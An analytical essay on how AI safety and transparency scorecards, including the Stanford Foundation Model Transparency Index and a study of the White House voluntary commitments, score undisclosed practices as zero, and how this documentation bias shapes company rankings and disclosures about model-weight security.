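# Scoring undisclosed safety practices as absent when AI companies are rated

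## How a scorecard treats a practice it cannot see

An AI safety scorecard is a published rating of how carefully companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, manage the dangers of those systems. Universities and non-profit organisations compile these ratings, mostly from documents that the companies chose to publish. Most raters apply a zero-credit rule, which means they award no points for a safety practice if they find no public evidence of it. The rule makes a rating easy to check and rewards companies that are open about their work. However, a company that guards its systems well but doesn't disclose how can get the same mark as a company that doesn't guard them at all.

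### How a rating is built

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a good example because it documents its rating step by step. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on matters such as testing models for dangers before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them have the model. The paper assesses whether the 16 companies that eventually signed kept their commitments.

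The companies' commitments are too vague to score directly, so the scorecard breaks each one into yes-or-no questions called indicators. The commitment on AI's risks to society, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, takes steps on privacy, and takes steps to protect children. The eight commitments produced 30 indicators, for a total of 480 marks across 16 companies.

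They also ignored anything published after 31 December 2024. To find evidence, the researchers first collected each company's main documents: blog posts, research papers, policies, and model cards, which are published with a model and describe its properties and safety tests. A script then put each of the 480 questions to Perplexity, an AI search service, and the researchers read the pages it returned and combined them with the first set. They accepted only what a company had deliberately published about itself, which ruled out leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

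Two authors independently marked all 480 items, and each had to give a source and a quotation for every mark. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. A company's total is the average of its indicators, all weighted equally, so one yes or no moves it by 3.3 percentage points.

Other raters use the same basic method with different evidence and scoring. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026. Its staff add news reports and a 35-question company survey to the public documents. Seven outside experts then review this material and give a letter grade for each domain, weighting the indicators as they see fit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies 65 weighted criteria only to safety frameworks, the documents in which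 companies set out how they will identify and manage severe risks from their models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, and its team asks each company to prepare a report on itself before scoring begins.

These choices determine which indicators are left blank because the search found nothing. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers count a whistleblowing policy as evidence even if a company describes it only in its survey answers. Under the White House study's rules, that indicator would have been blank unless the company had also published the policy. Stelling and colleagues mention that Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming (attacking a model to find dangers nobody had listed in advance) in a 2022 paper. They reasonably exclude such papers, because an old paper may record a discontinued experiment rather than a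 standing practice. Still, "no evidence" on a scorecard means only that the raters found nothing in the sources they agreed to search by their cutoff date.

### Four situations, two marks

One indicator in the White House study is whether a company gives access to its model weights only to staff who need it. Whether or not a company does this, it may or may not make the fact public, which gives four possible situations.

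| Situation | What the company does | What an outsider can find | Mark under the zero-credit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published practice | Limits access | A document describing the limits | 1 |
| Undisclosed practice | Limits access | Nothing | 0 |
| Admitted absence | Does not limit access | A statement that it has no such limits | 0 |
| Silent absence | Does not limit access | Nothing | 0 |

A scorecard gives a zero both to a company that follows a practice without disclosing it and to one that lacks the practice and says nothing, because outsiders cannot tell the two apart. A company that admits it lacks the practice also gets a zero, even though outsiders then know the practice is absent. The rule rewards openness, so it is odd that a company gains no points by admitting a gap instead of hiding it.

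Wang and colleagues define a 0 as meaning that their search "did not surface such documentation", either because they found no relevant document or because the documents they found were not sufficient. The score therefore records the result of a search, whereas the paper's title is about conduct, namely whether companies make good on their commitments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may well keep their promises without publishing evidence of it.

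A little notation shows how large the distance can get. For indicator i, let xᵢ be 1 if the company has the practice and 0 if it does not, and let dᵢ be 1 if the raters find published evidence and 0 if they do not. Under the zero-credit rule the company's score over n indicators is

S = (1/n) Σ xᵢdᵢ

while the share of practices it really has is

P = (1/n) Σ xᵢ.

The difference is

P − S = (1/n) Σ xᵢ(1 − dᵢ),

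which is simply the share of indicators on which the company has an undisclosed practice. Suppose two companies each have 20 of 30 practices, and one publishes evidence for 18 of them while the other does so for 9. They score 60% and 30%. The whole gap is documentation bias, a rating's tendency to favour companies that publish more over companies that do as much but publish less. The bias can also reverse an order. A company with only 12 practices that documents all of them scores 40%, ahead of the quiet company with 20. Stelling and colleagues concede exactly this about their own rating: a company with strong internal practices might score below one with weaker practices and clearer documentation. Without independent auditing, they add, outsiders cannot tell which case they are looking at.

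The formula relies on published claims being true and the search being complete, and neither is fully the case. The Future of Life Institute states that its team cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed in its framework to share evaluation results but then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Wang and colleagues found that companies take old documents off their websites or bury them several layers deep, so searches miss some of them. A company's score can therefore overstate or understate its practices, though the zero-credit rule itself can only lower the score.

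The rule does more harm on some indicators than on others, because the share of blanks that are real absences varies. Suppose half of all companies have some practice, and companies without it say nothing. If nine in ten of those that have it publish the fact, about 91% of the blanks are real absences, so a zero is usually right. If only two in ten publish, the figure drops to 56%, only slightly better than chance. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, belong near the first case, since a bounty that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. Security around model weights is closer to the second. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have security reasons for not describing those defences, and that full openness could weaken them. A zero is therefore much stronger evidence of absence for bug bounties than for weight security, but a plain average treats the two zeros alike.

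### Other ways to treat a blank

Raters have at least five alternatives.

- They can leave the indicator out and average the rest, which gives a known-only score, best read next to its coverage, the share of indicators for which any evidence turned up.
- They can give partial credit for thin evidence, as Stelling and colleagues do on a scale where a bare mention earns 10% and only a complete lack of any mention earns 0%.
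- They can impute, filling the blank with an estimate such as the average of similar companies.
- They can report a range, from a lower bound that counts every unknown as zero to an upper bound that counts every unknown as full marks.
- They can have someone check in private, so that an auditor or a regulator sees the evidence and the public sees only the finding.

Raters can also leave an indicator out earlier, when they draw up their questions. The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it, and that it looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This avoids giving an unfair zero to a company that keeps its spending secret, but it also leaves a practice the institute calls critical without a mark. Companies cannot get credit privately through the institute's survey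 either, because the institute prints their answers in full in an appendix.

### Why raters choose zero

Scoring an undisclosed practice as zero spares raters from guessing whether it exists. To estimate a score from similar companies instead, they would have to decide which companies are similar, and a company that disliked the result could dispute that decision for months. A zero records that raters searched for evidence of the practice and found none. However, readers who treat the score as a measure of safety, rather than of what companies have disclosed, are assuming that the practice is absent.

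Others can also check zeros. Wang and colleagues released a justification and references for all 480 marks, and Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning, with supporting quotations, for each of the 780 marks they gave. A reader can confirm a point by opening one link but must repeat the search to confirm a zero. A company can overturn a zero by pointing to one overlooked document. The marks also depend on judgment, and the two scorers in the White House study first disagreed on about a quarter of the items, partly because the commitments were vague and partly because some companies wrote in much more detail than others.

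Most of the moral case for the rule is that it gives companies an incentive to publish, since publishing can turn a zero into a point. Wang and colleagues argue that this is fair because the companies "themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish". They think most companies could say somewhat more without harming their finances, reputation or security, though they grant that some information, such as material shared with governments, may not be the companies' to release. Stelling and colleagues go further, choosing criteria that in their view a company ought to document publicly. They accept that detailed commitments may expose it to legal liability, because they see accountability as the purpose of a framework. On this view it doesn't much matter whether a blank hides a good practice, because the company owed the public an account and did not give one. This position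 is coherent and probably the best defence of the rule, but it makes the score a measure of accountability rather than of which company is safer.

It is less clear whether companies respond to the incentive to disclose. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute announced that five leading companies had taken part in its survey for the first time, which Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called a win for transparency. Five companies also took part in the next edition, which covered nine companies instead of eight, and xAI did not respond. Of the companies Stanford CRFM contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% did in 2025. A company that doesn't mind a zero has little reason to disclose its practices, even if doing so would easily fix the score.

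### Who publishes the ratings and who reads them

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index about twice a year. The fourth edition came out in July 2026 and was still the latest that autumn. SaferAI, the non-profit behind Stelling and colleagues' paper, also keeps a public ranking of safety frameworks, which the institute says was last updated in July 2026. Academics at several universities produce Stanford's transparency index. Its third edition, from December 2025, was still current when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it in October 2026. The White House study was done only once. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, an earlier scorecard that the Future of Life Institute still uses for its list of safety research, was last updated in September 2025.

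A different kind of rating avoids part of the problem by testing the models directly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes one such tracker, run by the AI safety startup Gray Swan. Its 17 benchmarks measure such things as how often attackers can hijack a model with instructions hidden in the text it processes. A developer cannot score badly there by publishing too little. But no test of a model's behaviour will show who inside the company can copy its weights, or whether an employee who raises an alarm keeps their job. To learn those things, outsiders depend on documents or on someone with access.

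Stelling and colleagues expect their readers to be regulators, investors, businesses that build on the models, and civil society organisations. Some evidence from an older field suggests that ratings of this type get used. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Kogen (2024) of a 2018 index that scored technology and telecommunication companies on users' rights. Kogen reviewed the raters' internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others, and concluded that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy material.

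Many other people learn the scores from the press, often as a grade and a rank. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) opened with the finding that companies had weakened key safety commitments, then reported Anthropic's C+ and the changes in the rankings. Some outlets caution readers about what a score means. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. Exame, a Brazilian business magazine, suggested that companies choosing AI tools use the Stanford index to work out what to ask suppliers, and told readers that the score measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is. This distinction does not weaken the Stanford index, which is meant to measure disclosure.

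## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: scoring disclosure itself

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they tell the public about their main foundation model, a large general-purpose model like those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. A Stanford-led team of university researchers has published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Because the index measures openness, the team can score silence as zero without guessing at what a company does in private. Readers can also compare the three editions to check whether this scoring gets companies to say more.

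### From request to score

The third edition of the index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release; and 36 cover what happens once people use it. Each indicator comes with notes on what counts and a sample answer that would earn the point.

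In April 2025 the team asked 23 companies to report on all 100 indicators. Seven agreed and had four weeks to do so, or six with an extension. The team then chose six companies it considered too significant to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, and compiled their reports itself from company websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. The other companies got no score. Microsoft, which took part in 2024 but declined in 2025, therefore has no 2025 score, while xAI scored 14 without submitting a report.

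Two team members scored every answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 marks and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to object to its draft scores, which in many cases led to long exchanges by email and video call. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to 18.9 answers, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. The increase reflects both new disclosures and material the scorers had missed or misread. Raters who skip this step probably publish a good number of wrong zeros.

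The searches also missed information. For the six companies that sent no report, the team ran an AI agent alongside researchers, who spent weeks on the task. The agent found relevant material the researchers had overlooked on 13 indicators per company, on average, and missed material they had found on eight. It also returned pages that only looked relevant, so the team had to check everything by hand.

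### Two of Anthropic's zeros

The team publishes every company's answers with a score and a short reason for it. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which covers the Claude 4 models, gives Anthropic a zero on two items even though the company explained why it did not disclose the information.

Indicator 2 covers the five largest public datasets that went into the model. The sample answer is a single sentence naming two well-known collections, The Pile and CommonCrawl. Anthropic replied that the information is proprietary and kept private to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. The team noted the explanation and gave a zero. The zero is right because readers learned only that Anthropic is withholding the list on purpose, and nothing more about the datasets.

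Indicator 7 concerns what the company pays for licensed data, such as news archives. A company can earn the point by describing the payment terms for its five largest sources or by stating that its contracts forbid it to disclose them. Anthropic again answered that the information is proprietary, and added that disclosing licensed sources doesn't necessarily make development more responsible. It got a zero because it had not claimed that a contract prevented disclosure. If its contracts do forbid disclosure, saying so would have earned Anthropic the point without telling the public any more about the payments.

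The team introduced this kind of credit in 2025, partly because of conversations with companies. The index also awards points when a company says it lacks a piece of information and names who has it, as when a developer rents computers and only the cloud provider knows how much energy they used. That seems fair, since the company cannot publish a number it doesn't have. The case for crediting a contract is weaker because the company agreed to its terms. A developer that wants to keep its payments secret can sign a confidentiality clause and get the point, while one that openly says it prefers secrecy gets nothing. In defence of the rule, a claim about a contract is specific and could embarrass the company if false, whereas any company can call its information proprietary.

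Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators. Amazon acknowledged that it does not disclose the information on 33, and Google did so on 30. Google sometimes gave more specific reasons. It argued that details of its training data could help someone poison that data, and that exact computing figures, combined with other facts about a model, could help competitors or attackers work out how Google built it. These may be good reasons, but the index gives no points for them. Wan and colleagues note that companies used to write nothing on some of these indicators, so the reports have at least replaced some silences with open refusals that readers can dispute, an improvement the scores don't capture.

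Anthropic got some of its zeros for partial disclosures. It named two methods for cleaning its data, deduplication and classification, but introduced them with the word "including", so the team could not tell whether the list was complete. It described protections for the people who label its data, but not their pay. The team found examples of the instructions given to these workers in Anthropic's older research but did not know whether they were still in use, much as Stelling and colleagues set aside the company's 2022 red-teaming paper. All three disclosures got the same score as a flat refusal, which makes the yes-or-no scale a crude measure of openness.

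### Disclosure is not safety

In the notation used for the White House study, a company's score under the zero-credit rule was the average of xᵢdᵢ, where xᵢ recorded whether it had the practice and dᵢ whether the raters found evidence. Here xᵢ mostly drops out:

S = (1/n) Σ dᵢ

with dᵢ equal to 1 if the company has given a clear enough public answer, whatever that answer is. An admitted absence can therefore earn a point. In the second edition, several developers scored on data-labour indicators by saying that they used no outside workers. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, explain that some developers missed points on safety mitigations because they never stated that they had applied none. This fixes the oddity of a scorecard that treats a company that admits a gap no better than one that hides it.

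A few indicators still depend on conduct, such as whether a company has a body that reviews models before release or runs a bug bounty. A company that keeps its review board secret can object that its zero on that indicator misrepresents it, as it could with a zero on a safety scorecard. It cannot make that objection about most of the other indicators.

The total is misleading if readers take it as a grade for safety. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. It earned the point for evaluating risks by publishing its Granite model's scores on a set of harmful prompts. Those scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.87, where higher is better, but much worse scores would have earned the same point. Only about a quarter of the indicators deal with risks, safeguards, monitoring and accountability. The others include the water used in training, the languages in the data and the company's organisation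 chart.

Companies can rank differently on the safety questions alone than they do overall. Writer, a startup that sells AI to businesses, scored 72 overall and OpenAI scored 35, but on the ten indicators about a model's risks and built-in safeguards, OpenAI earned seven points and Writer four. Writer's overall lead came largely from data, computing power and usage, where it was very open and OpenAI disclosed almost nothing. The ten indicators also measure what the two companies published about safety, which may differ from what they do.

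### What changed between 2023 and 2024

When the first edition came out, its lead author, Rishi Bommasani, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that he hoped the ranking would motivate companies to be more open. The ten companies in that edition averaged 37. Seven months later the average was 58, and all eight companies scored both times had improved, by 19 points on average.

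In 2024 the team kept the same 100 indicators and standards, but instead of searching the internet for information as it had in 2023, it asked companies to write reports. Of the 19 companies it contacted, 14 did. Companies could use these reports to publish information for the first time, and on average they disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which earned them 14.2 points. Without those points, the 2024 average would have been about 44, seven points higher than in 2023. That increase could come from a different mix of companies, material the first search had missed, or documents that companies had published in the meantime.

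Much of the new information was substantial. Writer disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 specialised chips for 74 days, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, released the first model card for its Jurassic-2 model. The average score on computing power across all companies rose from 17% to 51%. Other gains were easier to make. The average score on data labour rose from 17% to 50%, but it was 36% without the three developers that said they used no outside labour.

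It is less clear whether the ranking itself made companies more open. Bommasani and colleagues borrowed a test from an audit of face recognition software, in which the firms audited the first time had improved by the second, while the newcomers had the flaws the first group once had. If the 2023 ranking had put pressure on the companies in it, they should have scored well above the newcomers in 2024. They scored about one point higher, and OpenAI, which was in the 2023 ranking, gained only one point. The comparison with newcomers is rough, because four of the six had released their model weights, and developers who do so tend to score higher. The newcomers could also prepare using the 2023 indicators. Still, the result suggests that the direct request for a report did more than the earlier ranking.

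The 2024 edition also included only companies that had agreed to take part. Cohere and Inflection, which had scores in 2023, declined and were left out. Bommasani and colleagues say only that the index "likely contributes" to the improvement, and they note that companies rarely reveal why they change what they publish.

### The fall in 2025 was smaller than it looked

In 2025 the average score fell to 40.69. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported this as a fall in openness but cautioned that the criteria had changed. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) repeated the figures, under a headline about safeguards, as evidence that overall disclosure had declined.

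The two averages cover different sets of companies. Five of the 14 companies in the 2024 edition were not in the later one, and the four new companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. The table shows the nine companies that appear in both editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | IBM |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Writer |
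| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | AI21 Labs |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Google |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Amazon |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Meta |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Index team |

The average for these nine fell from 55.3 to 49.2, a drop of six points instead of 17. Mistral accounts for four of the six. The average for the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years barely changed, from 56.0 to 54.1, although IBM gained 31 points and Meta lost 29.

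The team also wrote 55 new indicators, altered 36 and kept only nine unchanged. Many became stricter. A developer could once earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company could therefore publish as much as before and still lose points. The total scores don't show how much of the remaining drop comes from stricter indicators and how much from companies disclosing less.

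The best evidence of a real decline comes from comparing what the same company disclosed on the same subject in both years. Wan and colleagues found several withdrawals:

- AI21 Labs had said in 2024 that it trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (word fragments), and had given figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions. In 2025 it published none of these.
- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and later stopped naming one.
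- Meta had given both the type and the number of chips it used, and in 2025 gave the type and the total hours of use but not the number.
- Meta also published no technical report for Llama 4, its 2025 flagship, although it had published a detailed one for Llama 2.

The companies were describing newer models in 2025, so they had not withdrawn a statement about the same product. But AI21 Labs presumably still knows how much data it uses and had published the number before, and the prospect of a zero was not enough to make it do so again.

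### Companies that write their own reports

The seven companies that prepared their own 2025 reports averaged 54, and the six whose reports the team compiled averaged 25. Wan and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to companies being able to disclose information in their own reports that no search would find. The gap was widest for data, computing power and cost. For 59% of the indicators in those areas, the only companies that scored were those that wrote their own reports.

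They also consider whether secretive companies are less likely to write a report. To check, they looked at six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as released model weights or terms of use, where writing a report should make no difference. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. So the reporting companies were probably more open to begin with, but the difference is much smaller than the gap in total scores. Six indicators is a small sample, and nearly every company publishes some of this information anyway.

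A score thus partly reflects how much work a company is willing to do for the index, which is a form of documentation bias even when documentation is what is being rated. IBM followed the format of the team's sample answers almost line by line. One company declined to take part because its staff were too busy. This bias tends to favor large firms in sustainability ratings, but in this index two startups, Writer and AI21 Labs, came second and third, ahead of Google, Amazon and Meta.

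The results on weight security are a small sign that the process can draw out information even on a sensitive subject. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed enough about how they prevent theft of their model weights to earn the point. Wang and colleagues had found nothing public from 11 of 16 companies at the end of 2024, and Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement to new disclosures that the index led some companies to make. The two studies covered different companies and set different standards, so the real improvement is probably smaller than the difference between these figures. Still, the disclosures weaken the argument that companies cannot describe these defences at all without putting them at risk.

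### What the team concludes about incentives

Wan and colleagues argue that openness mostly reflects how much each company cares about it, since nothing in the industry forces companies to disclose or stops them. Their main evidence is the spread of scores. IBM earned all 34 points on what goes into a model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

The index's findings also suggest that incentives affect disclosure, and these differ by company. Copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to keep quiet about training data. Publishing test results on a model's abilities helps to sell it, whereas publishing its risks may invite legal claims, and companies do disclose more about abilities than about risks. Businesses that build products on a model want to know what is in it, and the four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that sell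 to both businesses and consumers. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy and might well have published most of what it disclosed without an index. A high score may help IBM's sales far more than those of Midjourney, which sells image generation to consumers.

The biggest developers fall in between, with Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all scoring between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If that is right, a public ranking sets a minimum for what they disclose but gives them little reason to exceed it. That minimum doesn't seem very firm, given how far Meta's and OpenAI's scores fell. The team doesn't expect market pressure to improve disclosure about training data, computing power or the effects of models after release, and suggests that governments consider stepping in.

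The next edition, which had not appeared by mid-October 2026, will be even harder to interpret, because European Union law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The team matched its 2025 indicators to the EU's template for these summaries and expects scores on those indicators to rise. If they do, the law will be a more likely cause than the index. Higher scores on items the law doesn't cover, such as the cost of building a model, would be better evidence that the index is getting companies to disclose more.

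## The White House commitments study: zeros for protecting model weights

Wang and colleagues set out to learn whether companies had kept their promises to the White House, a harder task than the transparency index's. Companies scored worst on their promise to protect model weights, which is also the promise they have the best justification for saying little about.

### How the marks fell

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%, and Apple came last with four, or 13.3%. The average was 52.3%. To earn a point, a company needed public documents "sufficient to demonstrate that the company satisfied" that part of a commitment, so doubtful cases scored zero, including several of Apple's. Apple had a Responsible AI team, described how it attacks its own models to find flaws, and said it intended to label AI-generated images. It got no points for these because it did not describe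 the team's powers, the results of the attacks, or any labels already in use.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 39.0%. Membership earned two points, because the raters accepted the Forum as a channel for sharing information about risks, but that explains less than seven percentage points of the gap. The first seven companies to sign also scored higher than the later ones, and Wang and colleagues suspect that their businesses fit the commitments more closely. That seems likely, since a company that builds large models has more red-teaming results to publish than one that mostly adds AI features to older products. Documentation bias probably widens the gap too, but its effect can't be measured from the marks alone.

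Wang and colleagues write that Anthropic and Microsoft tied with OpenAI at 83.3%, but the full set of marks in their appendix adds up to 24 points for Anthropic (80%) and 22 for Microsoft (73.3%). The paper's average for Forum members matches the appendix, so OpenAI leads alone.

### Eight points out of 48

Three indicators cover model weights. They concern whether the company has security controls specific to the weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats (employees who might steal or leak them), and whether it limits access to staff who need it. With 16 companies, that makes 48 marks. The appendix has eight points that rest on evidence:

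| Indicator | Companies with a point |
|---|---|
| Security controls for the weights | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Insider threat detection | Anthropic |
| Access limited to staff who need it | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

Eight out of 48 is 16.7%, which the abstract rounds to 17%. Eleven companies have nothing, and no company has all three points.

The appendix, however, gives Palantir three more points. Palantir sells data-analysis software, and the raters gave it full marks on weight security by default because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. Counting these points would raise the average to 11 out of 48, or 22.9%, with ten companies at zero and Palantir at full marks, but the paper reports eleven companies at zero and none with full marks. It also reports a total of 36.7% for Palantir, which is 11 points, while Palantir's marks in the appendix add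 up to 14. The 17% figure therefore holds for the headline results, and it is the better figure anyway because the three extra points don't measure how anyone protects weights.

A known-only score would be useless here. No company publishes a statement that its weights are poorly protected, so every company with any accepted evidence on one of these indicators got the point. The known-only average would be 100%, with 17% coverage.

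### What the raters found and rejected

In about a dozen of the 40 zeros, the raters found something related and decided that it fell short, although the phrase "11 of 16 companies at 0%" suggests that they found nothing about most companies.

| Company | What the raters found | Why it earned no point |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Use of SOC 2, a security standard that outside auditors check | Not specific to model weights |
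| Cohere | Only employees who need it for their role can reach its cloud infrastructure | Cloud infrastructure is not the same as the weights |
| Inflection | Limits on access to data and code | Data and code are not the weights |
| Anthropic | Tools for managing access, as part of its security standard | No statement that they restrict access to the weights |
| IBM and Nvidia | Both sell security services of this kind | No clear statement that they use them for their own models |
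| Meta | A stated intention to detect insider threats | No evidence that it had started |

Each decision follows the study's criteria, which exclude general good practice in cybersecurity and require a statement about the weights themselves. Meta's zero is clearly right because Meta described only an intention. Cohere's two zeros are more debatable. If Cohere keeps its weights on its cloud infrastructure, as seems likely, then restricting access to that infrastructure also restricts access to the weights. Google got its point on access for controls that admit only necessary personnel "for business purposes", which the raters took from a document about how Google protects its production services. As the appendix describes it, Google's evidence is no more specific to weights than Cohere's. Both points would have raised Cohere's overall score from 43.3% to 50%, level with Nvidia's.

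The raters were more generous on other indicators. They gave several companies the point for protecting children because of a partnership with the child-safety organisation Thorn. Meta got the point even though, as Wang and colleagues point out, encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The raters credited constructive steps despite contrary behaviour because the White House had left "protecting children" so vague. The commitment on weights is more precisely worded, so they could require companies to meet its exact terms. As a result, a company could get nothing for substantial work on securing its weights, even though a modest step on a vaguer commitment could earn a point.

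Even for bug bounties, where a company's silence ought to be good evidence that it has none, a zero did not always mean there was no programme. Eight companies scored zero on both bounty indicators, which surprised Wang and colleagues, but some bounties are by invitation only. Anthropic and Inflection each earned a point for setting up an invitation-only programme. Cohere had one too but got a zero, because it had published too little for the raters to judge what the programme did.

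Some of the zeros for weight security don't measure nondisclosure, because the question barely applies. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama 3.3, IBM's Granite 3.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4, so it makes little sense to ask who inside those companies can access them. The three companies do have other weights to protect, including those of unreleased models, and the White House commitment covers such "proprietary and unreleased" weights. But a study that looks mainly at flagship models is unlikely to learn much about them. Counting Palantir, four of the eleven zeros are weak evidence of how well a company protects its weights. Wang and colleagues partly concede this when they recommend tailoring future commitments, because weight security made little sense for companies that largely do not develop models.

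### Full marks for having nothing to watermark

The raters gave full points, not zeros, to companies to which the watermarking commitment did not apply. This commitment asks companies to mark AI-generated audio and images as such, and it has four indicators. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Cohere and IBM, had no flagship model that produced audio or images, and the raters gave them all four points by default. As a result, watermarking had the highest average score of any commitment in the study, at 92.2%, or 59 of 64 points, and at least 32 of those points were given by default.

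There is a case for awarding points when a commitment does not apply. Wang and colleagues were asking whether companies kept their promises, and a company that makes no synthetic images has not broken a promise to label them. They also disclose that the high average comes from such cases. But the four points are worth 13.3 percentage points, as much as Apple's entire score. Inflection and Adobe both scored 36.7% overall. Adobe earned its watermarking points by building tools that attach a record of origin to images, while Inflection got them because it makes a text chatbot, to which the commitment did not apply. If the raters had left the four indicators out for Inflection and averaged the other 26, it would have scored 26.9%, about ten points behind Adobe.

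The obvious fix is to leave out inapplicable indicators, which requires no guess about what a company does in private. The raters knew that Inflection's flagship models did not make images, but they did not know whether Adobe ran an insider-threat programme. Neither full marks nor zero is a good way to record either case.

### What a company can safely publish about its defences

Wang and colleagues concede that full openness carries a security risk and that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything. They cite a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, as evidence that protecting weights is still an unsolved problem. They answer the security objection by pointing out that "every indicator is met by at least one company", which suggests to them that the other companies could say more without weakening their security.

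That evidence is a little thin. Only Anthropic met the indicator on insider threats, and outsiders can't tell whether these disclosures did any harm, because a thief who used published information would not announce it. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also have a lot to lose from a theft, and all of them judged that they could publish something.

A better argument for the same conclusion is that the indicators don't require the details a thief would want. Someone planning to steal model weights would like to know where the company stores them, which security products guard them, which jobs come with access, and what behaviour sets off an alarm. A company could earn all three points without publishing any of that, just by stating that it has controls for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and restricts access to people whose job requires it. All 16 companies had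 already publicly promised these things when they signed the commitments. A thief would assume that they had kept the promise, so he would learn almost nothing from a confirmation, and it might put him off.

Some companies disclosed more than the indicators required. Anthropic wrote that it was putting in place two-party controls, which stop any one employee from acting alone, along with named frameworks for writing software securely. OpenAI described a service called AccessManager that manages access to sensitive resources, including weights. These details are probably still safe to publish, since a thief who knows about two-party control still has to corrupt two people instead of one.

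In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers now summarise this principle as "no security through obscurity", and by that standard a company that is afraid to describe its defences may not have very good ones. The principle applies less well to companies than to ciphers. A leaked key is easy to replace, but a company cannot quickly change its buildings, suppliers or staff. Publishing a cipher also lets experts find its flaws, whereas nobody outside a company can test its internal network from a description. Insider-threat detection also depends on some secrecy, because an employee who knows exactly which downloads trigger an alert can stay below the threshold. So the principle supports publishing that a control exists and roughly how it works, but not how the company has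 configured it.

The safest facts for a company to disclose about its weight security are the favourable ones. Saying "we have an insider-threat programme" is harmless, but saying "we have no insider-threat programme" invites attack. The zero-credit rule gives no points for admitting a gap, but this does little harm here, because companies without a practice will stay silent whatever the scorecard offers them. For the same reason, a stronger incentive to disclose will never fill in all the blanks. If the zeros did reliably indicate absence, publishing them would give attackers a list of easy targets.

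The more harmless a disclosure is, the less it proves. Any company can write one sentence saying that it limits access to its weights, and the raters cannot check it. A useful disclosure has to be hard to fake and of little use to a thief, and a few kinds meet both conditions reasonably well:

- the name of an outside audit or certification the company has passed, with a statement that it covers the systems that hold the weights;
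- the date of the last test in which outsiders tried to break in, without the findings;
- the kind of attacker the defences are meant to stop, such as criminal groups or the intelligence services of a state.

The third kind of disclosure is the most delicate, because a company that claims only to stop criminals reveals that it may not stop governments. But an intelligence service capable of stealing the weights could probably work that out for itself. Cohere's SOC 2 disclosure was close to the first kind, but it didn't say that the audit covered the weights. A scorecard could ask for that statement, and the auditor would keep the evidence private.

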